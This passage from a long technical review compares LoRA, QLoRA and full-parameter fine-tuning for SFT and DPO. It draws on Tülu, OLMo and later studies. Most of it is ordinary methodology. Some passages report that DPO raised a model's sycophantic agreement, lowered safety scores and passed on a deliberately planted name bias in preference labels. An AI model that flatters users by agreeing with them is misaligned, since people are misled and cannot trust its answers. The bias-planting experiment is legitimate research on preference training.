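QLoRA and full fine-tuning scored within two points of each other on MMLU at every model size. Ivison and colleagues think this explains why Dettmers and colleagues found the two methods equal, since that earlier comparison relied heavily on MMLU.

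"Camels in a Changing Climate" attributes the AlpacaEval deficit to the open-ended nature of the task. But QLoRA also trailed full-parameter SFT by 8.5 to 13.5 points on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a single number as the answer. Before fine-tuning, the 7B model scored 12.0 on GSM8K. Full-parameter SFT raised that score by 22 points and QLoRA by 8.5, so the model seems to have learned less arithmetic from the same examples with QLoRA.

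At 70B, QLoRA also lost less on TydiQA, lowering the score from 62.6 to 60.9, while full-parameter SFT lowered it to 53.6. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, QLoRA improved on the pretrained model more than full-parameter SFT did at both 13B and 70B. That result does not fit the explanation that QLoRA simply changes the pretrained model less.

The published averages appear to contain two errors. The eight scores for the full-parameter 70B model average 72.4, which matches the figure elsewhere in the paper, so the gap at 70B is probably 1.4 points, not 2.4. At 7B, the comparison uses a TruthfulQA score of 40.8 for the full-parameter model, but another table lists 50.2. The higher score would widen the 7B gap from 5.3 points to 6.5. With both corrections, the gap shrinks more steeply with model size than the published averages show.

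### Differences in settings and Ai2's later advice

The two SFT runs differed in more than the method:

| Setting | Full-parameter SFT | QLoRA SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ ($1\times10^{-5}$ at 70B) | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Maximum length | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Rank and alpha | none | 64 and 16 |
| Hardware | Google TPUs | Nvidia A100 GPUs |

The software differed too. Ivison and colleagues chose the QLoRA settings from smaller experiments, as the best that fitted their computing budget.

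Of these differences, the learning rate is the most likely to have skewed the comparison. QLoRA's rate was five times the full-parameter rate at 7B and 13B, half of what the usual tenfold rule would give. At 70B, where the gap was smallest, the ratio was ten. The choice of learning rate may therefore explain some of the narrowing of the gap with model size, but not all of it, because the gap also shrank from 7B to 13B, where the ratio was the same.

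Ai2's *Tulu 1 and Tulu 2 Documentation*, the guide to its training software, supports the same conclusion. It recommends a rank of about 256 and a learning rate of about $2\times10^{-4}$, four times the rank and twice the rate in the paper. On a 7B model, a rank-256 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices has about 640 million weights, nearly a tenth of the model. According to the guide, LoRA sometimes fell behind full fine-tuning in long, complex generation but matched it for most purposes. The guide gives no scores to check this against, so the claim rests on the developers' experience.

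Ai2 also found that QLoRA usually did about as well as LoRA. If so, rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits is unlikely to have caused the SFT gap.

The software includes a script for DPO with QLoRA, so the missing experiment was possible. But the guide says, "We have not trained models with this," and warns that the script may need more tuning. Full-parameter DPO on a 7B model needed at least eight 80 GB GPUs, so the script would have appealed to anyone with less hardware.

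Ivison (2023) explained the decision in *Camels in a changing climate*, a blog post about the same project. The team had hoped to train a 70B model on one 80 GB GPU. They first tried to match Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using QLoRA with various settings. They could match its MMLU score fairly easily but tended to fall behind on AlpacaEval, and eventually dropped QLoRA. They still trained and released the QLoRA models in the table, in case others found the adapters useful.

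### What full-parameter DPO changed in Tülu 2

For DPO, Ivison and colleagues used the original Zephyr settings at every model size, with three epochs on UltraFeedback, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a beta of 0.1. The table shows how each score changed from the full-parameter SFT model.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
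| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| Average length of AlpacaEval answers | +15% | +37% | +40% |

The 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, which tripled its odds of winning, while the odds at 7B doubled. Its gain in percentage points was the smallest because its win rate started closer to the 100% maximum.

At 7B, the win rate rose by 11 points, but the MT-Bench score didn't rise. An adapter run at this size could therefore match the full-parameter model's MT-Bench score without learning anything from the preference pairs.

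DPO's main drawback was worse performance in languages other than English, with the TydiQA score falling to 39.7 at 13B and 35.8 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training data shifted the models away from multilingual text, and that adding multilingual examples might prevent much of the loss.

Longer answers could also explain part of the TydiQA result. The test measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right. TydiQA scores fell most at the model sizes where AlpacaEval answers had grown most. Reading a sample of the TydiQA answers would help distinguish a loss of language ability from a change in style.

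An adapter version of Tülu 2 would have to be judged against both the gains and these losses. If adapter DPO at 70B gained 4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 8 on TydiQA, it would look less harmful than full-parameter DPO, but it might only have changed the policy half as much in the same way. A better test would train the adapter until it matched the 8.5-point AlpacaEval gain of full-parameter DPO, with answers of similar length, and then compare its TydiQA loss with the full-parameter loss of 17.8 points. The adapter run would also need to start from the full-parameter SFT model, because the QLoRA SFT model scored 7.3 points higher on TydiQA before DPO.

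TruthfulQA can't measure drift here because UltraFeedback includes prompts from it. Ivison and colleagues found this overlap and left the test out when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback. The overlap also makes the original Zephyr model's high TruthfulQA score hard to interpret.

### The DPO stage in Tülu 3 and OLMo

Ai2's later recipes kept DPO but changed the loss. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, divided each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens:

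$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Tülu 3 sets beta to 5, which isn't comparable with Tülu 2's 0.1 because Tülu 3 divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length in tokens. If both responses are 250 tokens long, a beta of 5 has the same effect as a beta of 0.02 in standard DPO.

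Lambert and colleagues tested settings on an early SFT model with UltraFeedback and averaged the scores over their evaluation suite.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, Tülu 2 settings | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
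| Length-normalized | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

The settings that had worked for Tülu 2 now left the model slightly worse than before DPO. In the three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate, the average improved steadily as beta rose, but only up to the SFT model's score. This would be expected if those runs had moved the model too far from the SFT model and a higher beta limited the movement. At a beta of 5, reducing the learning rate or the number of epochs worked better than raising beta. These look like single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the 9-point drop at a beta of 2 is large.

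The final Tülu 3 models were trained with DPO for one epoch, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for the 8B model and $2\times10^{-7}$ for the 70B and 405B models. The DPO stage was almost certainly full-parameter, because the settings include no LoRA rank or alpha, the learning rates are typical of full-parameter training, and the 70B run took 19 hours on 64 H100 GPUs. To save memory, Lambert and colleagues computed the reference log-probabilities in advance and processed the chosen and rejected responses separately, and they found that the training losses were nearly identical to those of the standard method. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the manual page for the newer script, describes the same caching and includes no adapter recipe.

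OLMo is Ai2's series of language models with openly released training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the Tülu 3 recipe to these models and likewise reports no adapter run for DPO. Its scores before and after DPO, together with those for the largest Tülu 3 model, give a newer baseline for what full-parameter training does:

| Model | DPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
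| OLMo 2 7B | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 10.2 → 27.9 | 61.1 → 60.8 | 94.6 → 93.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 11.5 → 38.3 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 94.3 → 90.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 16.9 → 44.1 | 76.1 → 78.0 | 93.8 → 91.9 |
| Tülu 3 405B | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 30.4 → 49.8 | 84.4 → 86.6 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a stronger baseline model than the original and corrects for answer length, so longer answers alone don't explain the large gains. MMLU scores barely fell for any model, but the average safety score fell for all four, so an adapter comparison that measured drift only by MMLU would not detect the decline in safety.

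The best full-parameter learning rate also varied widely between models. OLMo 2 32B did best at ten times the rate Ai2 used for Tülu 3 70B, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that OLMo 2 models needed much higher rates than Llama 3.1. Multiplying a full-parameter rate by ten is therefore a poor way to set an adapter's rate if the full-parameter rate was published for a different model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) lists the same loss and beta, again with no adapter settings. The learning rate was $1\times10^{-6}$ for the 7B chat model, $8\times10^{-8}$ for the 7B reasoning model and $7\times10^{-8}$ for the 32B reasoning model. Performance rose with training and then declined, at a point that depended on the task, so the developers tuned the number of preference pairs as a form of early stopping. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which covers a 7B model with a different architecture, gives a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$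 and also lists no rank or alpha.

Benchmark averages can also hide changes in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The rate also depended on which part of the preference data the model was trained on.

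### Whether the SFT gap should carry over to DPO

One reason to expect the gap to carry over to DPO is that DPO also trains on long responses, where Ai2 saw LoRA fall behind. If an adapter can't represent the changes that good long answers require, it still can't when trained with a different loss.

Starting from a weaker SFT model would also lower the score after DPO. The 7B QLoRA model scored 56.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT. Even if DPO added 11.2 points, as it did for the full-parameter model, the score would be 67.3, still below the 73.9 that full-parameter SFT reached without DPO. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 124-million-parameter model, where LoRA trailed full-parameter training by 2.2 points of accuracy after SFT and 1.6 after DPO. The LoRA DPO run started from the LoRA SFT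 model, so some of the remaining gap probably came from SFT.

However, a DPO adapter avoids that inheritance if it starts from a full-parameter SFT model, which anyone can download. The remaining question is whether an adapter can make the changes that DPO itself requires, which are probably much smaller than those in SFT. Tülu 2's full-parameter SFT and DPO stages each took between 5,000 and 6,000 steps, but the learning rate in DPO was 40 times lower at 7B. For the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model, the learning rate summed over the whole DPO run is about 0.00005, or 0.3% of a typical weight of 0.02. A small change can still have high rank, so this doesn't prove that an adapter could reproduce it.

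DPO also gives the model less to memorise. The Tülu 2 SFT data averages 1,097 tokens per example, or about 360 million in total, and SFT trains the model to reproduce the response tokens. UltraFeedback adds about 60,000 preference labels, each carrying at most one bit of information. The model can also learn style and length from the paired responses, so these counts overstate the difference, but an adapter is still less likely to run out of capacity in DPO than in SFT.

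Results from other training methods are mostly encouraging for adapters. Ivison and colleagues noted earlier work in which low-rank adapters performed well in RLHF. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) reports comparable MT-Bench scores for LoRA and full-parameter training with SteerLM, a mainly supervised alignment method, so adapters don't always trail full-parameter training even when the training is supervised. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason by reflecting on their own attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full-parameter accuracy on a mathematics competition, a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

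The Tülu 2 result is therefore a good reason to prefer full-parameter SFT when resources allow, but only weak evidence against using an adapter for the DPO stage that follows.

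## Controlled experiments on full-parameter, LoRA and QLoRA training

In 2026, Ferrara and colleagues ran a matched comparison of full-parameter and LoRA DPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, to check their LoRA settings before moving to larger models. With a learning rate ten times the full-parameter rate, LoRA came very close to full-parameter DPO on every measure they took. Neither Zephyr nor Tülu 2 came with such a comparison. Comparisons at 7 billion parameters or more are scarce and have gaps, so much of the remaining evidence comes from other training methods.

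### A matched DPO comparison at 0.5 billion parameters

Ferrara and colleagues tested how much of a bias in preference labels DPO passes on to the policy by planting a bias of known size. They signed most of the responses in 7,177 UltraFeedback pairs with a name, taking the first names from published lists in which each name suggests both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs, based partly on the quality of the responses and partly on a built-in bias toward certain names. When two responses were identical except for the gender of the name, the annotators chose the one with the woman's name by about 2.6 to 1.

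To measure how much of this the policy learned, the researchers gave it 300 new questions and asked it to sign its answers. They read the probability of each of the 89 first names where the signature begins, rescaled these to sum to one, and added up the probabilities of the women's names. Counting the names in sampled answers would have been less accurate. The SFT model gave names coded as Black a total probability of 0.52, but 79% of its sampled signatures used one, because the sampling settings cut off less likely tokens. After DPO, almost every sampled signature had a favoured name, so counting would have hidden any remaining difference between runs.

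Every run used the same SFT model as its reference model, set beta to 0.1, and trained for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32. The LoRA runs put adapters with rank 32 and alpha 64 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which gave about 17.6 million trainable weights, or 3.6% of the model.

| Run | Learning rate | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a name coded as Black | Judge score | KL per token |
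|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 0.498 | 0.517 | −3.30 | – |
| Full-parameter DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.964 | 0.992 | −2.75 | 0.037 |
| LoRA DPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.952 | 0.988 | −2.71 | 0.038 |
| LoRA DPO | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.996 | 0.998 | −2.46 | 0.032 |

The judge is a reward model that scored the answers after the researchers removed the signatures. Higher scores are better. The KL is an average over generated tokens, so 0.038 amounts to about 11 nats over a 300-token answer.

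At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, LoRA and full-parameter DPO differ by 0.012 in the probability of a woman's name, 0.04 on the judge's scale and 0.001 in KL. Ferrara and colleagues describe these differences as within seed noise, which slightly overstates the match for the names, because full-parameter DPO's probability of a woman's name had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across three seeds. Full-parameter DPO moved the policy's log-odds by about 3.3 nats and LoRA moved them by 3.0, roughly 90% as far. A slightly higher learning rate for LoRA would probably have closed the gap.

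Both runs stopped well short of the ideal DPO solution. A preference of 2.6 to 1 is 0.95 in log-odds, and dividing that by a beta of 0.1 gives a target shift of about 9.5 nats. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods move at nearly the same speed when their learning rates differ by a factor of ten, but not that they would reach the same result with much longer training.

The run at $2\times10^{-5}$ learned more from the labels than full-parameter DPO and got a higher judge score at a lower KL. LoRA may produce more alignment per unit of drift, but there are simpler explanations. The KL figure is a per-token average, so answers about 19% longer would lower it from 0.038 to 0.032 even if the total stayed the same, and the calibration doesn't include answer lengths. The researchers also tried only one full-parameter learning rate, and a higher one might have shown the same pattern.

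Ferrara and colleagues also repeated all three runs with their own method, BA-DPO, which adds a trainable number to the loss to represent the annotators' shared bias. If that number accounts for the bias, the policy doesn't need to learn it. BA-DPO removed 90% of DPO's shift towards women's names in full-parameter training and 93% with LoRA at $5\times10^{-6}$, but only 72% with LoRA at $2\times10^{-5}$ and the same rank. The number ended at 0.67 or 0.68 in all three runs, but at the higher LoRA rate the policy had learned part of the bias before the number had grown large enough to account for it. They therefore recommend a LoRA learning rate of about ten times the full-parameter rate "and no higher".

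This is the cleanest DPO comparison available, but it uses only one small model, one seed and one rank. The target behaviour is also easy to learn. Choosing a certain kind of name at a fixed point in the answer may need only a few directions of change in the weights, so a rank-32 adapter could learn it and still struggle with something like better reasoning in long answers. The judge scores, which cover the rest of the answer, also match, but they come from a single 1.7-billion-parameter reward model.

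The same adapter settings did at least as well on the planted bias in larger models. With LoRA DPO, Mistral 7B reached a probability of 0.988 for women's names, and Llama 3.1 8B reached about 0.99. A rank-32 adapter has only about 1% as many weights as the 8B model, but that was clearly enough for this behaviour. Neither larger model had a full-parameter run for comparison. Each 0.5B run took between 70 and 150 minutes on one GPU, so repeating the calibration with more seeds, ranks and target behaviours would take little compute.

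### Comparisons at 8 billion and 124 million parameters

In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with both LoRA and full-parameter updates. They used solutions to GSM8K training problems, with correct solutions preferred to incorrect ones, and tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The LoRA runs used rank 16, a beta of 1 and three epochs.

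The study compared ordinary DPO with three other losses. The first, ADPO, which the study introduced, splits each response into up to 256 segments and applies the logistic loss to each segment separately. The second weights each token of an incorrect solution by how responsible it seems for the error. The third combines the two methods.

| Loss | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, full-parameter | MATH500, LoRA | MATH500, full-parameter |
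|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 64.37 | 64.37 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| ADPO | 68.08 | 67.32 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Token-weighted DPO | 67.90 | 66.19 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Token-weighted ADPO | 68.76 | 68.39 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

The row for ordinary DPO would be the most useful, but LoRA and full-parameter training have identical scores on both tests. Oi and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.19 points on GSM8K and 0.33 on MATH500 across three LoRA runs. If full-parameter runs varied as much and the two methods were equally good, they would tie exactly on both tests about one time in fifty. It seems more likely that the LoRA scores were copied into the full-parameter table, so this row shouldn't count as evidence that the methods match.

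With the other three losses, there is no sign that LoRA does worse than full-parameter training. LoRA led by 0.4 to 1.7 points on GSM8K, while on MATH500 it led twice and trailed once, never by more than six problems. However, Oi and colleagues give learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$ for LoRA and none for full-parameter training. If they used the same rates for both, the full-parameter runs had learning rates 40 to 80 times that of the Zephyr recipe, which could easily explain a small LoRA lead. Mathematical accuracy is also weak evidence of chat quality, and they didn't measure drift.

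Feng and Yang found that full-parameter training did better than LoRA on a small model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They used DPO to train it to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. It reached 90.05% accuracy with full-parameter training and 88.48% with LoRA. The evaluation set has about 40,000 examples, so random variation in which examples were included can't explain the gap, although each setting had only one run.

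The LoRA run started from a weaker SFT model, but the gap narrowed during the DPO stage, which added 0.78 points with LoRA and 0.18 with full-parameter training. This happened even though LoRA was at a disadvantage in tuning. Feng and Yang chose the DPO learning rate and beta using full-parameter runs and kept them for all later experiments, so LoRA apparently used the same learning rate as full-parameter training, $5\times10^{-6}$.

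The loss they print also has no reference model. With only two labels, it is the ordinary classification loss with the model's scores multiplied by beta. Their experiment is therefore closer to continued supervised training than to DPO on written responses, and the result is better evidence about fine-tuning very small models than about preference training.

### LoRA against QLoRA

Researchers at IBM and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, compared LoRA and QLoRA in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024). They ran more than 300 experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, using both SFT and DPO, but did not include full-parameter training. Their DPO runs used adapters with rank 16 and alpha 32, and lasted 700 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$.

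They concluded that LoRA and QLoRA perform similarly. The appendix tables support this for knowledge and reasoning tests but not for AlpacaEval, which compared the models' answers with GPT-4's. The table below gives the DPO results for BeaverTails, a dataset labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The last two columns give LoRA's score minus QLoRA's, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Preference trained | AlpacaEval, QLoRA | AlpacaEval, LoRA | MMLU difference | Big-Bench Hard difference |
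|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Harmless | 13.0 | 13.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Helpful | 15.3 | 19.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmless | 4.0 | 5.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpful | 3.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| LLaMA 1 | Harmless | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| LLaMA 1 | Helpful | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Vicuna 1.3 | Harmless | 10.0 | 13.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
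| Vicuna 1.3 | Helpful | 11.9 | 20.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

LoRA did better on AlpacaEval in seven of the eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, and never did better on MMLU. The largest AlpacaEval difference, 8.5 points for Vicuna, is more than four times the standard error you would expect from a test of 805 questions. The researchers used five seeds but don't report the variation between them, so it is hard to say which of the smaller differences would replicate.

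LoRA may have moved the policy further than QLoRA at the same settings, which would explain both its higher win rates and its slightly lower MMLU scores. But LoRA also led on AlpacaEval after SFT, again in seven of eight comparisons and by 2.0 points on average, so the cause may have little to do with DPO. The 4-bit models may have written worse answers from the start, or the evaluation conditions may have differed. Scores for the untrained models in 4-bit and 16-bit form would help separate these possibilities, but the appendix tables don't include them.

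Ai2 gave no scores to support its more favourable view of QLoRA, which was based only on supervised training. The Mila and IBM results are therefore better evidence about DPO. They suggest that QLoRA modestly reduces chat quality, but they don't show why.

The learning rate in these runs is ten times what Hugging Face recommends for LoRA DPO, which may have exaggerated both gains and damage. Mistral 7B, which had no instruction tuning before DPO, did especially badly. On a test where higher scores mean less toxic text, its score fell from 1.3 to −9.4 after training on helpfulness pairs. LoRA and QLoRA gave almost exactly the same score, so 4-bit rounding wasn't the cause. The missing SFT stage is a more likely cause, since full-parameter DPO on the same pretrained model also did poorly in the Zephyr paper's ablation.

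### Supervised training and adapter capacity

The most careful comparison of LoRA with full-parameter training is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not DPO. Its supervised runs trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tülu 3's instruction data and on OpenThoughts3, a set of long reasoning examples. The researchers varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition.

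High-rank LoRA and full-parameter training reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the smaller the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines explains this as adapters running out of capacity to store information from the training data. In a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full-parameter training on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, and Thinking Machines suggests these differences may be random variation.

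For DPO, a rough estimate can compare an adapter's capacity with the information in the preference labels. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks could store about 2 bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. At that rate, it could store about 6 million bits, about 100 times what UltraFeedback's preference labels can contain.

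A more pessimistic estimate assumes that the policy has to memorise the responses as well as the labels. If each response has 300 tokens and each token carries about 1 bit, a typical figure for supervised data, the dataset contains 36 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on the same model has about 42 million weights and could store 84 million bits, so it should still have enough capacity. These estimates don't cover how fast the adapter learns.

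Batch size may matter more for DPO than capacity does. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines found that the gap between LoRA and full-parameter training was small and shrank at a batch size of 32, but persisted at larger sizes. The matched DPO comparison by Ferrara and colleagues used a batch size of 32, so it probably would not have shown this problem. The Alignment Handbook's full-parameter recipe uses 128, and a LoRA run with that setting might show a deficit that the matched comparison did not.

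Run length also affects the best ratio of LoRA to full-parameter learning rate. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and LoRA learns faster as $B$ grows. Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the full-parameter rate for runs of under about 100 steps, and about ten times for longer runs. This fits the slow start of the Handbook's QLoRA run, although warm-up and batch size also contributed. DPO runs are often only a few hundred steps long, so their best ratio may be somewhat above ten.

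A comparison can also hold computation equal instead of steps. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full-parameter training per pass, because it skips the gradients for the frozen matrices. DPO's reference pass takes the same computation with either method, which brings the ratio closer to three-quarters. LoRA could then take about a third more steps for the same computation, and in the Zephyr reruns extra steps widened the gap considerably.

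### Reinforcement learning with adapters

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full-parameter training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on competition problems, rewarding each correct answer, and both methods reached the same best accuracy. LoRA also worked well across a wider range of learning rates. In larger runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the learning curves for LoRA at several ranks and for full-parameter training were nearly identical.

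They attribute this to how little the model learns from each example in this kind of training. The policy writes each response itself, so the only new information is the reward, which is about one bit if the answer is right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the rank-1 adapter.

DPO probably needs more capacity than this because the responses in its dataset usually come from other models and can teach the policy new facts, formats and habits. It probably still needs less than supervised training. LoRA did well at both ends of that range when its rank was high enough, so there is good reason to expect it to do well with DPO too, although these results don't test DPO directly.

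*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a less favourable result for LoRA. It used language models to score responses against written criteria, then trained the policy on those scores with either full-parameter updates or a rank-32 adapter, giving both methods the same computing budget.

| Source of the reward | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| A different judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
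| An ensemble of judges | 0.330 | 0.295 |

With full-parameter training, a better reward gave a better policy. With LoRA, all three rewards led to the same score, and the gap between full-parameter training and LoRA with the ensemble reward is larger than the uncertainty in LoRA's score (about ±0.02). The paper attributes this to the adapter having too little capacity. That is possible, but Thinking Machines' rank-1 results make it doubtful. A learning rate too low for LoRA would give much the same result, because an adapter that hardly changed the policy would leave all three runs close to the starting model's score. LoRA's responses were also two to four times shorter, which fits a policy that had learned less, since this kind of training often lengthens answers.

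The closest method to DPO in purpose is RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used PPO to train a LoRA adapter with 0.2% as many weights as LLaMA 7B. Their model did better than the full-parameter PPO model released by AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project, and training took two A100 GPUs instead of eight. Because AlpacaFarm had trained its model separately, differences in settings could explain the result.

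Sun and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and the model did no worse on AlpacaFarm's evaluation. The low-rank adapter may restrain the policy enough by itself, or the run may have been too short or too gentle for the penalty to matter. The researchers also found that PPO made responses less factual and that LoRA largely avoided this, which fits either explanation.

The same restraint may not carry over to DPO. The QLoRA reruns of Zephyr moved much further from the reference model on the chosen responses than full-parameter DPO did, so using an adapter doesn't by itself keep the policy close to the reference. PPO also has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because if the policy begins to write bad responses, the reward model scores them and training makes them less likely. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset.

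The penalty experiment has no direct equivalent in DPO either. PPO's penalty is a separate term that one can delete, but DPO's reference model is part of the log-ratio gap, so removing it changes, from the first step, which pairs have the most influence.

### Safety classification with 15 seeds

Most of the comparisons so far used one or very few runs per setting. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 15 seeds per method and set in advance how small a difference would count as equivalence. It trained a 400-million-parameter text encoder to label about 29,000 prompts as safe or unsafe.

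At the learning rates chosen beforehand, full fine-tuning led by two points, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs did worse than the worst full fine-tuning run. The researchers then searched six learning rates for each method and repeated the experiment with the best ones. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from a LoRA lead of 0.75 points to a tie, well inside the two-point margin they had set for equivalence.

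The best learning rates were $5\times10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $5\times10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, so the tenfold ratio held exactly. Both original rates had been four times too high, which hurt LoRA far more than full fine-tuning. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.65 after tuning. A comparison can therefore follow the tenfold rule and still be unfair to LoRA. Thinking Machines, by contrast, found a wide range of good LoRA rates in reinforcement learning. The classifier's adapters used a multiplier of 16, where 2 is common, which makes each update larger and may have narrowed the range of good rates.

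The gap in the first experiment widened from two points on familiar data to between six and eleven points on unfamiliar prompts. On a set that includes adversarial rewrites, LoRA scored 63.8% and full fine-tuning 69.6%. LoRA also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. DPO comparisons that test only on prompts like those in the preference data could miss a similar problem.

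The researchers also trained a decoder, the kind of model used for chat. LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning when the required output was longer, although the researchers had expected it to fall further behind. When the model had to write only a verdict, full fine-tuning led by 2.7 points. Adding a one-sentence reason improved LoRA by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning by 1.3, bringing both to about 82.6%. Adding a sentence of the same length with no real content did not help LoRA. These results are mildly encouraging for DPO, which trains on whole responses, but the reasons averaged only about 34 tokens, and the long answers that worried Ai2 run to hundreds.

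The classifier's loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, and each example carries one label. But the experiment had no reference model and measured accuracy on labels rather than the quality of written answers or the policy's drift, so the equivalence result may not carry over to chat models. The warning about tuning and seeds very likely applies to them too. Nearly all the direct DPO evidence comes from comparisons with a single run per method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites simulations in which such comparisons missed three out of four real improvements and reported a false one about a tenth of the time.

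### Different weight changes behind similar scores

LoRA and full-parameter training may change a model differently even when they score the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* examined the singular vectors of the trained weight matrices, which are the directions in which a matrix acts, ranked by how strongly it amplifies each one. Unlike full-parameter training, LoRA added strongly amplified directions that the pretrained model did not have, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions".

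LoRA caused less forgetting of prior knowledge than full-parameter training did, but the forgetting that did occur came largely from these directions. Weakening them after training made the model better at predicting text like its pretraining data, with very little loss on the new task. The researchers also expect this forgetting to build up over several rounds of LoRA training.

DPO makes smaller changes to the weights than most supervised training, so its adapters may add fewer or weaker directions of this kind. But using LoRA for both SFT and DPO means two rounds of adapter training. Starting DPO from a full-parameter SFT model would remove one of them. An experiment could weaken the new directions in a finished DPO adapter and measure win rate and KL again, which would show whether those directions carry the learned preferences or mostly add drift.

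## Experiments that vary beta, rank and learning rate

Experiments with adapter DPO suggest that lowering beta lets the policy change more, and that raising the rank beyond a modest size makes little difference. The learning rate probably matters more than either, but the most thorough learning-rate sweeps used supervised training rather than DPO. The main adapter study of beta and rank has no full-parameter run and reports no KL divergence, so it tests parts of the theory but does not settle whether adapter and full-parameter training give the same alignment.

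### Beta and rank in tool-using agents

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to test whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. Every run used LoRA DPO with an alpha of 32 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The runs covered ranks 16 and 64, betas 0.05 and 0.1, and three random seeds.

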